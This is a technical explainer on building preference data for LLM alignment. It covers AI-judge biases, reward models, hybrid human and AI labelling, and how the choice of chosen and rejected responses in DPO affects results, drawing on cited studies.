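**Scoring or comparing.** A judge can also score each response separately. For 12 responses, this takes 12 calls, while comparing every pair in both orders takes 132. The main drawback of separate scoring is that similar responses often get the same score. Lee and colleagues reduced such ties by averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, so a judge that gives an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.4 produces a score of 8.4.

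Scoring each text separately can be accurate. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025), scores from Qwen-2.5-72B correlated at 0.91 with a ranking built from human comparisons, while experts' own scores correlated at 0.85. Those were social-science texts, and chat responses to one prompt may be harder to tell apart. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a judge's scores favoured the same response as people's in 97.5% of 2,830 pairs, and nearly all the rest were ties. But those pairs were easy to judge, since people gave the better responses an average of 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the worse ones 0.12.

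**Rubrics.** A rubric splits the verdict into criteria, often with weights. Suppose evidence has a weight of 3 and readability a weight of 1. A report that scores 0.8 on evidence and 0.4 on readability gets (3 × 0.8 + 0.4)/4 = 0.7, and one that scores 0.5 on evidence and 0.9 on readability gets 0.6. One rubric rarely fits every question, so Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write a new one for each question (*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*). They rewarded the model when its rubric ranked two reports in the same order as human experts had.

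Having judges assess separate qualities instead of giving one overall verdict can also make the labels depend less on the choice of judge. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), judges assessed qualities such as correctness and completeness, and a fixed procedure turned the results into preferences. When the judge was changed, 91.7% of pairs kept the same preferred response and 1.2% reversed. But details of the rubric can still matter. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), reordering a rubric's contents changed which response came top in 21–38% of cases, even for the least biased judge. Shuffling the order at random helps.

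Asking one judge many times doesn't correct its consistent mistakes. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 randomly sampled judgements, agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how random the sampling was.

A panel of different judges should do better, and Song describes panels as a way to average out individual noise. The trouble is that judges tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, each of which 100 people had answered. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the panel is worth

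$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes, and no number of similar judges could exceed 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time. A test on preference pairs gave a similar value, 2.0.

The best single judge matched or beat the panel in every test, but a developer may not know in advance which judge is best, and a panel protects against picking a bad one. Training a judge on human verdicts may be a better use of effort. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which covers advertising in responses, one 8-billion-parameter judge trained on human preferences beat the majority vote of eight judges without that training.

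### Four biases of AI judges

Position bias is a tendency to favor a response because it comes first or because it comes second. On MT-Bench pairs, Norman and colleagues found almost none in Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Qwen 3 8B split its verdicts 69 to 31 between the two positions. Repeating the test wouldn't have revealed this bias, because Qwen gave nearly identical verdicts each time.

The bias also depends on the data. Claude Haiku 4.5 was close to even on MT-Bench, but on a set of summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026) it picked the second position in both orders 794 times and the first position in both orders only once. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) reports that most of the bias shows up on close pairs. The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders, then average the two verdicts or drop the pairs where they conflict. This doubles the number of judgments. Dropping pairs also removes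 many of the close ones, and on long texts it can remove most of the data. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 contradicted itself on 55.6% of the pairs in one dataset.

Length bias seems to have shrunk. Across the 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses was never above 0.011. But they used only one set of instructions, and a raw correlation can't separate a preference for length from a preference for quality, so judges may still favour longer responses elsewhere.

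People may also be biased toward longer responses. In the human evaluation by Lee and colleagues, summaries from a model trained on AI labels beat those from the SFT model 71% of the time, but only 59% after a statistical adjustment for length. Such adjustments are the usual remedy, though they can also discount real differences in quality, since a longer summary may cover more of what matters.

The clearest measurements of formatting's influence come from human annotators. Zhang and colleagues classified disagreements between annotators in two datasets and found that format played a part in 20% of those from MultiPref and 32% of those from HelpSteer2. AI judges tended to pick a clear winner even where people were split, so labels from one judge can impose a single taste on everyone. Developers can specify the format they want in a rubric. They could also strip headings and bullet points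 before judging, but this would hide cases where layout matters, such as when the user asked for a table.

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own responses. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which used medical questions, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names didn't weaken the effect, which was about 8% smaller when the names were revealed. Removing the rubric didn't weaken it either.

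Only some models favour their own responses when judging. After controlling for quality, *Play Favorites* (2025) found this bias in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in two weaker Claude models, and a bias against its own responses in Llama 3 8B. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own families. The best remedy is a judge from a family that wrote none of the responses, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour models that behave like them, regardless of who made those models. In a pool of models like UltraFeedback's, such a bias would raise some models' responses in the rankings for reasons unrelated to quality.

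### Reward models and programs

A reward model scores a response without writing any text, which makes it cheap to run over millions of responses. But someone has to train it on labels first, and it learns their errors. In tests by Lee and colleagues, reward models trained on human labels matched new human judgments on 72–79% of pairs, while those trained on AI labels matched on 68–74%. The best conventional reward model trained on the HelpSteer3 data scored 73.7% on JudgeBench, whose pairs have an objectively correct answer. By spring 2026, the best AI judges scored over 95% there, so a reward model now looks like a way to save money on easier pairs.

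The programs that check answers in RLVR can also label pairs by marking a response that passes as chosen and one that fails as rejected. Each check takes little computing time once somebody has supplied unit tests or a known solution.

Because the program tests something that has a right answer, agreement with people isn't a useful measure here. Its mistakes come from how it checks. Weak tests pass faulty code, a strict comparison may reject 0.5 when the solution says 1/2, and a check of the final answer can pass a response with bad reasoning. A pass-or-fail check also can't rank two responses that both pass.

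### The early test of AI labels, and what has changed

*Constitutional AI* had mixed AI labels with human ones, so it couldn't show whether AI labels were as good. Lee and colleagues compared them directly in 2023. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on labels from Google's PaLM 2, and then used each to train a policy with reinforcement learning. The second approach is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). People judged the results:

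| Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the SFT model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful responses preferred to the SFT model's | 64% | 63% |
| Responses rated harmless | 76% | 88% |

The differences in the first two rows are within noise. Even a judge as small as the policy gave useful labels, with a 68% win rate on summaries. Adding AI labels to human labels did not improve the results.

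The paper also reports that its best judge agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, while people agreed with each other on 73–77%. This comparison favours the judge, because the team tested it only on pairs where the human annotator was very confident.

In 59% of comparisons, people preferred a policy trained on labels that agreed with human judgments 78.0% of the time to one trained on labels with 76.1% agreement. That is a large effect for a difference of about two percentage points in agreement, but it comes from only two policies, and the better policy's reward model was the less accurate of the two.

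Since then, judges have improved much more on facts than on taste. These are the percentages of pairs on which four judges matched the reference label in the tests by Norman and colleagues:

| Judge | Released | MT-Bench (expert preferences) | JudgeBench (correct answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2 | 66.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8 | 95.6 |
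| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9 | 96.4 |

The MT-Bench scores have probably stopped rising because the experts disagree with each other. The scores also overstate agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 84.9% corresponds to a kappa of only 0.51. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but if chance agreement is one third, as they assume, 84.9% should give a kappa of about 0.77. Ties probably explain the rest of the gap, since the percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called ties.

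*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how developers began using AI judges to label pairs, and later also to test models and to score responses against rubrics during reinforcement learning.

### Sending only some pairs to people

If an AI judge is right on easy pairs, people's time is better spent on the others. The hybrid routing of Miranda and colleagues (2024) predicts which mix of human and AI labels would produce the best reward model, and assigns pairs accordingly. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, look for the pairs that the AI judge probably got wrong:

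1. GPT-4o labels every pair.
2. The team trains a reward model on these labels and ranks the pairs by how strongly it agrees with each label. The reward model learns the patterns that most labels share, so a label that it contradicts is suspect.
3. The team flips the labels that the reward model contradicts most strongly, and people label some of the next most doubtful pairs.
4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that looked safest. The cycle then repeats.
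5. The last reward model labels the whole dataset.

People labelled only 6–7% of the pairs. The table gives win rates after DPO against the SFT model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| Source of labels | HH-RLHF | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with people on suspect pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People | 55.7% | 60.2% |

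The choice of which pairs people labelled clearly mattered on HH-RLHF. Human labels on suspect pairs gained 8.9 points, while the same number on random pairs gained 3.3. The lead over all-human labels is small and may be noise. At the 2023 prices above, 100,000 labels would cost $67,000 if people labelled every pair and about $10,000 if they labelled 6% of them.

The test may overstate the benefit. On Reddit summaries, the method's reward model matched 88% of the human labels held back for testing, although people agree with each other on only 73–77% of such pairs, so the test labels were probably more consistent than new human labels would be. Human verdicts can also guide the judge directly, as in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which puts up to eight labelled examples in the judge's prompt.

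### Which source suits which task

For maths and code, a program is the best source of labels wherever tests or solutions exist. Where they don't, an AI judge is now a reasonable substitute, but only if it is strong. The worst judge Norman and colleagues tested picked the correct answer in only 65% of JudgeBench pairs.

On matters of taste, an AI judge can cheaply approximate what most people prefer, but it is a poor guide to how much people's preferences differ. A developer who cares about a particular audience needs several people from that audience to judge each pair, and should record splits and ties because a majority vote hides them.

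Safety labels depend heavily on the policy behind them. People disagree about when a model should refuse, so the developer has to decide and put the policy in writing. An AI judge can apply clear rules about as consistently as a person, which leaves people free for borderline cases. The judge should come from a different family than the models it assesses, because in *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, judges were modestly more lenient towards responses from their own family.

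In expert domains, specialists should provide the first labels, with at least two judging each pair. Their agreement shows which questions are settled enough to hand over to an AI judge. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), experts on emotional support agreed well on whether a response was soothing (kappa 0.80) but much less on whether it endorsed what the user had said (0.40). AI judges' agreement with the experts' average score was 0.63 to 0.72. An AI judge could reasonably take over the first question, but the experts would need to agree on a definition of endorsement before anyone's labels for the second would be very informative.

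## Deciding which two responses to pair

A developer with eight scored responses to a prompt can form 28 pairs from them, and usually keeps one or two. The obvious choice is to pair the best response, as chosen, with the worst, as rejected. This pair has both the best available chosen response and the widest quality gap, so if training on it works, the developer can't tell which of the two matters. Strong models are worth paying for if the quality of the chosen response matters most, but if a gap is enough, two cheap models will do, as long as one is clearly worse than the other.

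Two papers from 2025 seem to disagree about what matters in a preference pair. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the chosen response matters most. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues conclude that a gap in quality between the two responses can be enough to improve the policy, even when both are worse than what it already writes.

### The case for the chosen response

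Pan and colleagues argue from their formula for the end point of DPO training. They prove it with calculus, but there is a shorter route. Take two responses to one prompt, $a$ and $b$. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws, with frequencies $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the dataset contains "$a$ chosen, $b$ rejected" with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$ and the reverse with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. The DPO loss has the same form as the loss in logistic regression, so it is lowest when the margin equals the logarithm of the odds:

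$$\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)} - \log\frac{\pi(b)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\right] = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)}{\pi_l(a)} - \log\frac{\pi_w(b)}{\pi_l(b)}$$

This has to hold for every $a$ and $b$, so $\beta$ times a response's log-ratio must equal $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$ plus a constant that is the same for all responses to the prompt. Dividing by $\beta$ and taking exponentials gives the paper's formula, in which the policy's probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$.

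Suppose that a prompt has only good, fair and bad answers:

| | Good | Fair | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Among chosen responses | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Among rejected responses | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Chosen divided by rejected | 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Policy after DPO, beta = 1 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Policy after DPO, beta = 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.002 |

With beta at 1, the products are 0.2 × 5 = 1, 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, and dividing each by their sum gives the fifth row. The share of fair answers falls, even though they are equally common among the chosen and the rejected, because good answers take up more of the total.

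Pan and colleagues conclude from the formula that if beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, $\pi_l$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancel and the policy writes exactly like the chosen responses, no better. They also use it to argue that the rejected responses matter less than the chosen ones. If the chosen responses hardly ever contain gibberish, the ratio for gibberish is close to zero however often the rejected responses contain it, so adding gibberish to the rejected responses changes little.

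The first conclusion is weaker than it looks. The team used a beta of 0.1 in its experiments, which raises the ratio to the tenth power and allows the policy to be much better than the chosen responses. Even at a beta of 1, the policy in the table gives good answers 64% of the time, although only half of the chosen responses are good.

The independence assumption also limits the formula. In the example, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs combine a bad chosen response with a good rejected one. A careful judge who compared the two responses would never produce such a pair. If the data never contain the reverse of a comparison, the odds are infinite, and the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. The formula therefore works better when two models write separately and the label is fixed in advance than when a judge ranks a pool of responses.

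### Testing the chosen response and the gap separately

Pan and colleagues collected five responses to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored the responses with a reward model, and sorted them into five levels: best, high, medium, low and worst. They then trained the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3 with DPO on different pairings. For each pairing, the table gives the average gap in reward score and the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score, which was 12.7 before training. All results are averages of three runs.

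| Chosen | Rejected | Gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Worst | 3.6 | 25.8 |
| Medium | Worst | 4.4 | 26.7 |
| High | Worst | 5.3 | 30.9 |
| Best | Worst | 7.6 | 36.5 |
| Best | Low | 4.0 | 34.5 |
| Best | Medium | 3.3 | 34.2 |
| Best | High | 2.3 | 33.6 |

In the first four rows, the rejected response stays the same while the chosen response improves, and the score rises by 10.7 points. The gap between the two responses also widens, so the gain could come from either the better chosen responses or the wider gap. In the last four rows, the chosen response stays the same, and widening the gap from 2.3 to 7.6 adds only 2.9 points. The "best over medium" pairs also beat the "low over worst" pairs by 8.4 points, despite a slightly smaller gap.

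A second experiment separates the two more directly. The reward scores below are negative only because the scale has no natural zero.

| What changed | Average score of chosen | Gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better chosen, large gap | −5.15 → −2.98 | 3.45 → 3.54 | 24.3 → 33.0 |
| Better chosen, small gap | −6.59 → −3.56 | 1.49 → 1.34 | 21.3 → 28.4 |
| Wider gap, same chosen | −2.98 | 1.92 → 3.54 | 31.6 → 33.0 |
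| Wider gap, same chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 → 4.51 | 28.4 → 29.2 |

Improving the chosen responses while keeping the gap about the same adds 7.1 to 8.7 points on AlpacaEval, while widening the gap with the same chosen responses adds 0.8 to 1.4. These changes differ in size, but improving the chosen responses still has the larger effect per point of reward score. Raising the chosen response's score by one point adds 2.3 to 4.0 points on AlpacaEval, compared with 0.3 to 0.9 for widening the gap by one point. This is good evidence for the data that Pan and colleagues used, but all of their gaps were fairly large, so it provides little evidence about pairs that are nearly tied.

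### When DPO turns into SFT

Pan and colleagues also studied a form of online DPO in which the chosen responses are fixed and come from a strong source, while the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current policy. They showed that training this way is almost the same as SFT on the chosen responses.

The DPO gradient explains this. While the margins are small, every pair has a weight of about one half, and the rejected part of the gradient averages out to zero. That part pushes down each response in proportion to how often the policy generates it, and because probabilities must sum to one, pushing them all down together has no net effect. This leaves the push towards the chosen responses, which is SFT, and a weak pull towards the reference model.

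The experiment agrees with the theory. On UltraFeedback prompts, online DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and continued SFT scored 35.8. On a smaller set of prompts from Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7. DPO scored slightly higher in nine of ten comparisons across five benchmarks, so the rejected responses may have contributed a little.

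A developer who already has excellent responses may therefore do nearly as well with SFT on them as with DPO against the policy's own samples. But the result doesn't extend to DPO on a fixed dataset, where the rejected responses don't come from the current policy, so the rejected part of the gradient doesn't cancel. The result also doesn't cover the online recipe for Apertus, where both responses come from the policy and a judge decides between them.

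### The case for the gap

The delta learning hypothesis of Geng and colleagues is that preference optimisation on some pairs can make a policy better than the chosen response, even though that response is no better than what the policy can already write and so SFT on it doesn't help.

Their simplest test counts bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote an average of 5.9 such headings when a prompt asked for bold sections. The team then trained it on responses with two or three:

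| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 | 4.4 |
| SFT on responses with 2 | 2.9 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 2 chosen over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 chosen over 3 | 6.1 |

SFT pulls the model towards the number of headings in its training examples. DPO keeps pushing it in the direction from the rejected response to the chosen one, so it doesn't stop at three headings. After DPO training, the model turned almost every word into a heading. The experiment shows that training on two weak responses can move a policy past both of them, but also that the result can be very bad when they differ only in something superficial.

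General quality is harder to control than headings. Geng and colleagues removed all responses from UltraFeedback by models about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better. SFT on the chosen responses in the remaining pairs lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average score over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on those pairs raised it to 64.5. In another test, they trained the 8B model to prefer its own responses to those of the 3B model, and its average rose by 0.4 points. With the labels reversed, it fell by 0.7. These effects are small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

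In their main experiment, Geng and colleagues replaced the Tülu 3 preference data. They kept the prompts and the starting model, but had Qwen 2.5 3B write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B write every rejected one. They used no judge, whereas GPT-4o's labels for the original data had cost about $10,000.

| Benchmark | Qwen 3B itself | Policy before DPO | After DPO on Qwen pairs | After DPO on Tülu 3 data |
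|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 77.7 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 84.2 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 63.1 | 31.2 | 42.6 | 42.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.0 | 71.3 | 78.6 | 80.4 |
| DROP (reading) | 31.5 | 61.2 | 62.0 | 62.5 |
| Average of 11 | 57.5 | 57.2 | 63.4 | 63.0 |

The cheap pairs matched the expensive ones on average. The 0.4-point lead means little, since both teams chose the best of several runs.

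Qwen 3B is about as good as the policy on average but twice as good on MATH, so the gain there could come from chosen responses that are better than the policy's own. IFEval is stronger evidence for the hypothesis, because the policy gained 7.3 points by learning to prefer the responses of a model that scored 7.3 points lower. Similarly, in the Llama pairs, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 on GSM8K, slightly below the policy's 76.0, and training the policy with DPO to prefer the 3B model's responses to the 1B model's raised its score to 81.5.

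Without a judge, the larger model's response is assumed to be the better one. GPT-4o agreed with this labelling on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Size is a worse guide to safety. Qwen 3B is easier than Qwen 1.5B to trick into harmful answers, and the policy became easier to trick too. Its average score on three tests of resistance to such tricks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Training on the Tülu 3 data also lowered the score, to 79.1. A developer who relies on the gap between two models should check that the preferred model is better on everything that matters.

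### Why two weak teachers can help a stronger student

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler model. Here a model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between that direction and the correct one.

Suppose the correct direction is due north. A student with 80% accuracy points 36 degrees away from north, and two teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy point 54 and 72 degrees away. Imitating either teacher would turn the student further from north. But preference training moves the student along the *difference* between the teachers, towards the better one and away from the worse one. The northward part of each teacher's direction is the cosine of its angle, which is 0.59 for the better teacher and 0.31 for the worse, so the difference has a northward part of 0.28.

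The difference also contains the teachers' mistakes, which point sideways. These do harm if they line up with the student's own mistakes. Write $\alpha_0$, $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ for the cosines of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The student improves, at least at first, if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0 \times (\text{overlap of the student's errors with the difference in the teachers' errors})$$

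In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the overlap is tiny. For the three models above, at least 90% of possible teacher pairs help once there are more than 2,000 dimensions. The left side shrinks as the student gets better, so a strong student gains less from the same teachers. Training also has to stop in time, because the sideways errors add up.

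The proof helps explain why weak pairs can work, but it treats the teachers' errors as random. Two real language models differ systematically, such as in how often they use bullet points, and those differences recur across pairs. This may partly explain why Curci and colleagues found in October 2026 that data from a single pair of models did worse than data from many.

### How large the gap has to be

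To see how the size of the gap matters, Geng and colleagues took seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and made a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs. They always labeled the larger model's response as the chosen one. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5.

Performance after DPO rose with the gap until the gap reached about 0.55 points, then stopped rising. Both the Tülu 3 data and the pairs from Qwen 3B and 1.5B have larger gaps than that, which helps explain why they did equally well even though GPT-4o gave their chosen responses average scores of 4.44 and 3.98. Chosen responses from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the policy, gave smaller gains, but once the model writing them was about as good as the policy, using a stronger one added little. SFT, by contrast, improved steadily with stronger models' responses, but even SFT on the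 72B model's responses gained less than DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model.

Training on two of the 21 datasets made the policy worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and the 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The small gap between chosen and rejected responses doesn't explain this alone, because according to Pan and colleagues' formula, training on nearly identical sets of chosen and rejected responses should leave the policy about where it was.

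Geng and colleagues found that the probabilities of both the chosen and rejected responses fell during this training. They suspect that the policy was learning to avoid responses much better than its own. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) describes a mechanism consistent with this finding. The logarithm in the loss is steeper at low probabilities, so as a rejected response becomes less likely, lowering its probability further has a larger effect on the loss and can come to dominate training. If the chosen response also becomes less likely, the lost probability goes to responses that aren't in the data, and nothing in the data ensures that these are good.

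Rejected responses can do damage, even if their exact quality often makes little difference. A developer with access to only very strong models should probably not train a much weaker policy on pairs in which both responses come from those models.

### How far the two results agree

Both teams trained the same SFT version of Tülu 3, so the starting model can't explain the disagreement. But they measured results differently. Pan and colleagues relied mainly on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, while Geng and colleagues averaged 11 benchmarks, most of which have fixed answers. In the second experiment by Pan and colleagues, improving the chosen responses added only 0.7 to 3.1 points on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), IFEval and GSM8K, much less than it added on AlpacaEval. The difference in measures is only part of the explanation, though, because the Qwen pairs also did well on AlpacaEval,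 scoring 36.1 against 32.8 for the Tülu 3 data.

The measures of quality also differ and can't be converted into each other. Geng and colleagues found a plateau at a gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale. Pan and colleagues used a reward model whose scores run from about −25 to 21, and their smallest gap was 1.3. If that gap was already past the plateau, that would explain why they found that widening it did little.

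Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses matters until it reaches the policy's own level. Much of UltraFeedback comes from 2023 models, so many of the lower-ranked responses were probably below that level, and replacing them with better ones should have helped under either view. But the step from "high" to "best" chosen responses added 5.6 points on AlpacaEval, more than any other step, although the gains should have levelled off by then. Perhaps even the "high" responses were worse than the policy's own, which could be checked by scoring the policy's responses with the same reward model. The reward model and AlpacaEval's judge may also give high scores to the same features. Picking the response with the highest reward would then keep raising the AlpacaEval score after other abilities had stopped improving.

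The formula is compatible with both results. Suppose the policy initially gives good, fair and bad answers with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The chosen responses come from a weaker model, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the rejected ones from an even weaker model, with 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The ratios of chosen to rejected probabilities are 1.5, 1 and 0.75. At a beta of 1, the policy ends up giving good answers 71% of the time, although only 30% of the chosen responses are good. SFT on the chosen responses would instead lower the policy's share of good answers from 60% towards 30%.

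The formula only reweights answers the reference model can already generate. Training on weak pairs can therefore make a policy favor the better of those answers, but it is unlikely to add new knowledge. On PopQA, a test of obscure facts, the Qwen pairs raised the score by only 2.1 points, and the Tülu 3 data by 0.7.

The first priorities are a clear quality gap between the two responses and a chosen response about as good as the policy's own. Once both are in place, improving the chosen response helps more than making the rejected one worse, at least when the aim is better chat.

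### Pairs for reasoning models

Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested the hypothesis on an 8-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family that writes out long chains of reasoning, using 16,500 maths problems. One dataset paired correct and incorrect solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. Another paired a weak 7B model's solutions with those of a weaker 3B model, without checking any answers. DPO gave similar gains with both. SFT on the 7B model's solutions made the policy worse.

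The team then kept the 3B model for the rejected solutions and used increasingly strong models for the chosen ones, up to 49 billion parameters. Maths scores hardly changed, while science and code scores kept rising. Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the wider gap. However, the chosen solutions also got better as the gap widened, so either could be the cause, as in the first four rows of the table from Pan and colleagues.

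Lee and colleagues also tried all four combinations of correct and incorrect solutions, both from the same 4B model. The policy's maths score was about 71.1% before training and between 71.9% and 73.0% afterwards. Preferring correct solutions to incorrect ones did best, but even the reverse brought a gain. They conclude that the model learns mostly from the quality of the reasoning and less from the final answer. That may be right, but solutions that reach the wrong answer should on average contain worse reasoning, so preferring them ought to hurt. Some of the gain probably comes from DPO training on this kind of text regardless of the labels, and differences of a point may be partly noise.

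An AI judge scored each solution on qualities such as whether each step follows from the previous one. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gap in one of these qualities did about as well as training on all 16,500. On hard maths problems, training on the full set gave a score of 60%, and the selected sets came within 0.65 points. Using fewer pairs saves training time, but we can't tell from this comparison whether 5,000 random pairs would have done just as well.

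### Picking two responses from many samples

Developers usually sample several responses from the policy and pair the best with the worst. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found that this method eventually produces worse results as the number of samples grows, even though more samples give a better best response. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-adjusted AlpacaEval score rose from 45.2 with 5 samples to 46.9 with 20, then fell to 43.0 with 60 and 42.0 with 400.

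To find out why, they used the mean and standard deviation of each prompt's scores to pick responses at seven positions: the best, the worst, the mean, and one and two standard deviations above and below the mean. They trained four models on each of the 21 possible pairings, 84 runs in all, with 200 samples per prompt. Pairs generally worked best when the rejected response was near two standard deviations below the mean and the chosen response was either the best or two standard deviations above the mean.

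They repeated some of the pairings for Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples. In each row below, the chosen response is the best of the 400.

| Rejected response | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations above the mean | 28.4 |
| 1 above | 42.3 |
| At the mean | 48.2 |
| 1 below | 48.3 |
| 2 below | 49.1 |
| Worst of 400 | 42.0 |

This table is also relevant to the dispute between the two papers, because the chosen response never changes. Widening the gap adds almost 20 points at first, then nearly nothing, and eventually lowers the score. Pan and colleagues may have seen such a small effect because all their pairs had gaps in the range where widening makes little difference.

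The worst response becomes more extreme as the number of samples grows. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected distance of the worst of $N$ samples from the mean is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$$

for large $N$. More exact values are 1.2 standard deviations for 5 samples, 2.7 for 200 and 3.0 for 400. Xiao and colleagues argue that such extreme pairs make the policy overfit. The best-over-worst pairs had the lowest training loss of the six datasets they compared but not the best results, which suggests that the policy could tell the two responses apart too easily. A likely reason is that the worst of 400 samples is often a rare failure, such as an answer that breaks off or repeats itself, and the policy has little to gain from avoiding something it almost never does.

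The size of the effect probably depends on beta. The team trained this Llama model with a beta of 0.01, which lets the policy move very far from the reference model. They trained Mistral-7B-Instruct with a beta of 0.1, and it improved slightly with more samples before it declined.

Estimating a standard deviation takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues suggest a simpler rule that uses the best of all $N$ samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. With this rule, results improved for all four models as $N$ grew from 5 to 200, apart from a small drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct between 100 and 200. The worst of five is on average only 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, which isn't close to the position that did best, but anything from the mean to two standard deviations below it works about equally well in the table. Avoiding the extremes seems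 to matter more than hitting an exact point.

The same caution may apply to using the highest-scoring response as the chosen one. In the runs with 400 samples, using a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave a result of 50.7, slightly higher than the 49.1 from using the highest-scoring response, with the same rejected response in both cases. The difference could be due to chance or to errors in the reward model, which is likely to have overrated the response it scored highest out of 400.

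The gain from sampling this much is small for the compute it takes. Going from 5 samples to 400 means generating 80 times as many responses, and it raised the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 45.2 to 49.1 in the team's own runs. An earlier paper had already reported 48.2 for the same model with five samples.

Most developers take far fewer samples, so pairing the best response with the worst is still reasonable for them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese open models, describes sampling four responses per prompt from each SFT model, scoring them with gpt-oss-120b, and pairing the highest with the lowest. The worst of four is about one standard deviation below the mean, and the worst of the 12 samples in the Apertus recipe is only about 1.6 below. The LLM-jp team also discarded every pair in which one response was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to keep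 the policy from learning that longer answers are better.

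## Removing surface cues that give the label away

A shortcut feature is a surface property, such as length, bullet points, bold text or emojis, that predicts the label without making a response better. The DPO loss falls whenever the policy makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one, so the policy can lower the loss by favouring bold text as well as by favouring correct answers.

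In *DCRM*, Huang and Goyal (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7B-Chat on pairs in which Gemma-2-9B wrote every chosen response and Mistral-7B wrote every rejected one. Gemma used more emojis and bold text, and after training LLaMA did too. Five of the ten tokens whose frequency rose most were emojis. LLaMA's unadjusted AlpacaEval win rate fell from 10.4% to 9.0%. They also describe a case in which people wrote the chosen solutions to school maths problems and the policy itself wrote the rejected ones. The human solutions contained more digits, and the policy learned to write more digits too, often in repetitive and meaningless calculations. Its accuracy on GSM8K fell from 23.9% to 18.2%.

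### Why more data of the same kind doesn't help

At the start of DPO, every pair has a weight of one half, so the first step moves the policy along the average difference between chosen and rejected responses. If the chosen responses have more bullet points on average, that step favours bullet points.

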